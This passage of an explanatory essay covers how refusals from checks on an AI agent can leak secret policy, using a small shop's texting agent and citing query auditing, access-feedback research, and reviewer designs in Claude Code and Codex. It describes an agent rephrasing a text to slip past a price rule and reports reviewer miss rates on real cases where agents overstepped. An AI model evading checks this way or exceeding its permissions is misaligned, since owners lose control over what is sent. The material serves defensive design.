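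If a rule checks secret records, a refusal can reveal what is in them even when no reason is given. Suppose the owner keeps a private list of customers who are disputing a bill, and a rule refuses any text that offers one of them the option to pay later. The agent can't read the list. But if this is the only rule that such a text could fail, a refusal shows the agent that the customer is on the list.

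Database researchers have studied this last problem for statistics on private data. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers, and an automatic auditor refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of them. Someone asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest number and gets "denied".

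The largest of three numbers that add up to 15 can't be less than 5. If it were 7, the answer would be safe, because the questioner wouldn't know which number was 7 or how the other two divided the remaining 8. The answer reveals all three numbers only if the largest is 5, because then they must all be 5. The questioner can therefore work out from the refusal that all three are 5.

The slides also give a solution, the *simulatable* auditor. Someone who can't see the secret data must be able to predict every refusal from the questions and the earlier answers. A refusal then reveals nothing about the data beyond what those answers already revealed. However, the auditor also has to refuse some harmless questions. In the example, it would have to refuse the second question whatever the numbers were, even when the largest was 7 and answering would have done no harm.

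The shop can apply the same principle by sending every offer to pay later to the owner for approval. The agent always gets the same note, "The owner will decide", so the note can't reveal who is in dispute. The owner's decision could still reveal this, so the harness shouldn't report the decision to the agent.

### Choosing what each refusal discloses

The owner can decide separately for each rule how much to explain about a refusal. *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) describes a system that regulates feedback this way. The paper focuses on users who lose access because of conditions that change unpredictably, such as the time of day or the temperature of a room. They need to know what would restore their access, but a full explanation could expose a confidential policy.

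The Know system represents an access policy as a decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. When it refuses a request, it uses cost functions to choose feedback relevant to the user. A set of rules called the *meta-policy* limits how much of the access policy that feedback may disclose.

A meta-policy for the shop, with the agent restricted to current jobs, might be:

| Rule that failed | What the refusal discloses | What it withholds |
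|---|---|---|
| Sending hours | The hours and the earliest permitted time | Nothing |
| Price | The quote for the job | Nothing, since the agent can read it |
| Known customers or opt-outs | "The shop can't text this number" | Which of the two rules failed |
| Admissions of liability | The purpose and an alternative | The list of phrases |
| Offers to pay later | "The owner will decide", every time | Whether there is a dispute |

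A missing reason can reveal a secret. If the shop explained every refusal except those based on the list of disputes, an unexplained refusal would identify a customer on that list. To prevent this, the shop has to use the same vague message for several rules, or give the agent the same answer whether or not the secret condition holds.

This approach has not become standard. More than twenty years later, *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) still describes authorization methods as notorious for giving users no meaningful feedback.

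Among systems for agents, Sapien comes close to full disclosure. It returns the failed test's code with each refusal, and before work starts it adds the whole policy to the agent's context, including the code of every test and the rule writer's explanation. Tiffany and colleagues also gave the policy to the model that searched for attacks on it, so their security figures don't depend on keeping the rules secret, which makes the disclosure less risky than it sounds. They assumed an attacker who already controls the agent, so the figures can't show whether secrecy would have stopped some of the remaining attacks.

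GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a design that gives the agent less information. If an administrator sets a tool to "Always Deny" for a user's role, GitLab doesn't show the tool to the agent. An agent whose plan needs the tool gets an error that the tool is unavailable. Leaving out the reason does little harm here, because no change to the call would make it permissible. But "unavailable" might also mean a temporary fault, so adding words such as "and will stay so for this task" could prevent some pointless retries.

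### Rephrasing and evasion

A reason for a content refusal invites the model to change its message, and some changes are what the owner wants. Suppose the quote for a repair is £85, but the mechanic has also replaced the brake pads and the bill is now £95. The model proposes a text that gives the new price, and the check refuses it because the price differs from the quote. The owner made this rule so that customers would hear about a higher bill from a person who can explain it. The model could then write either of these:

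- "Your bike is ready. Please call us about the bill before you collect it."
- "Your bike is ready. It came to a little more than we quoted, payable on collection."

Neither text contains a price, so both pass the rule. The one that asks her to call is honest rephrasing, because it gives her the news and leaves the bill to a person. The one that announces a higher bill is evasion, because it passes the rule but violates the policy by doing what the owner wanted to prevent.

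The owner can tell them apart by asking whether she would still allow the text if the rule could check its meaning. The model's motive doesn't matter, because the customer would get the same unwelcome surprise even if the model wrote the evasive text while honestly trying to help.

Two AI companies put this distinction into the refusal itself. When a reviewing model blocks an action in Claude Code's auto mode, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not work around the block. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar instruction in Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user.

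In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of its internal use of the feature, the reviewer refused seven of 10,000 actions. Codex continued with a safer alternative after four refusals and stopped to ask after the other three. That is the intended behaviour, but seven refusals are too few to estimate how often Codex responds this way, and the snapshot doesn't show who judged the alternatives to be safer.

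The model may ignore such an instruction, so something has to check the next attempt. Anthropic has the reviewing model judge what an action would do, however the agent has worded it. The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use the reason for a refusal to argue its case. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is available.

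This reviewer catches some evasions that a fixed pattern would miss, but it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

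The shop sends few enough texts that a person can do this review. When the agent changes the wording after a content refusal, the harness can hold the new text and show it to the owner along with the refused one and the rule's purpose. Refusals based on time don't need this step, because code can confirm that a rescheduled text has the same recipient and wording.
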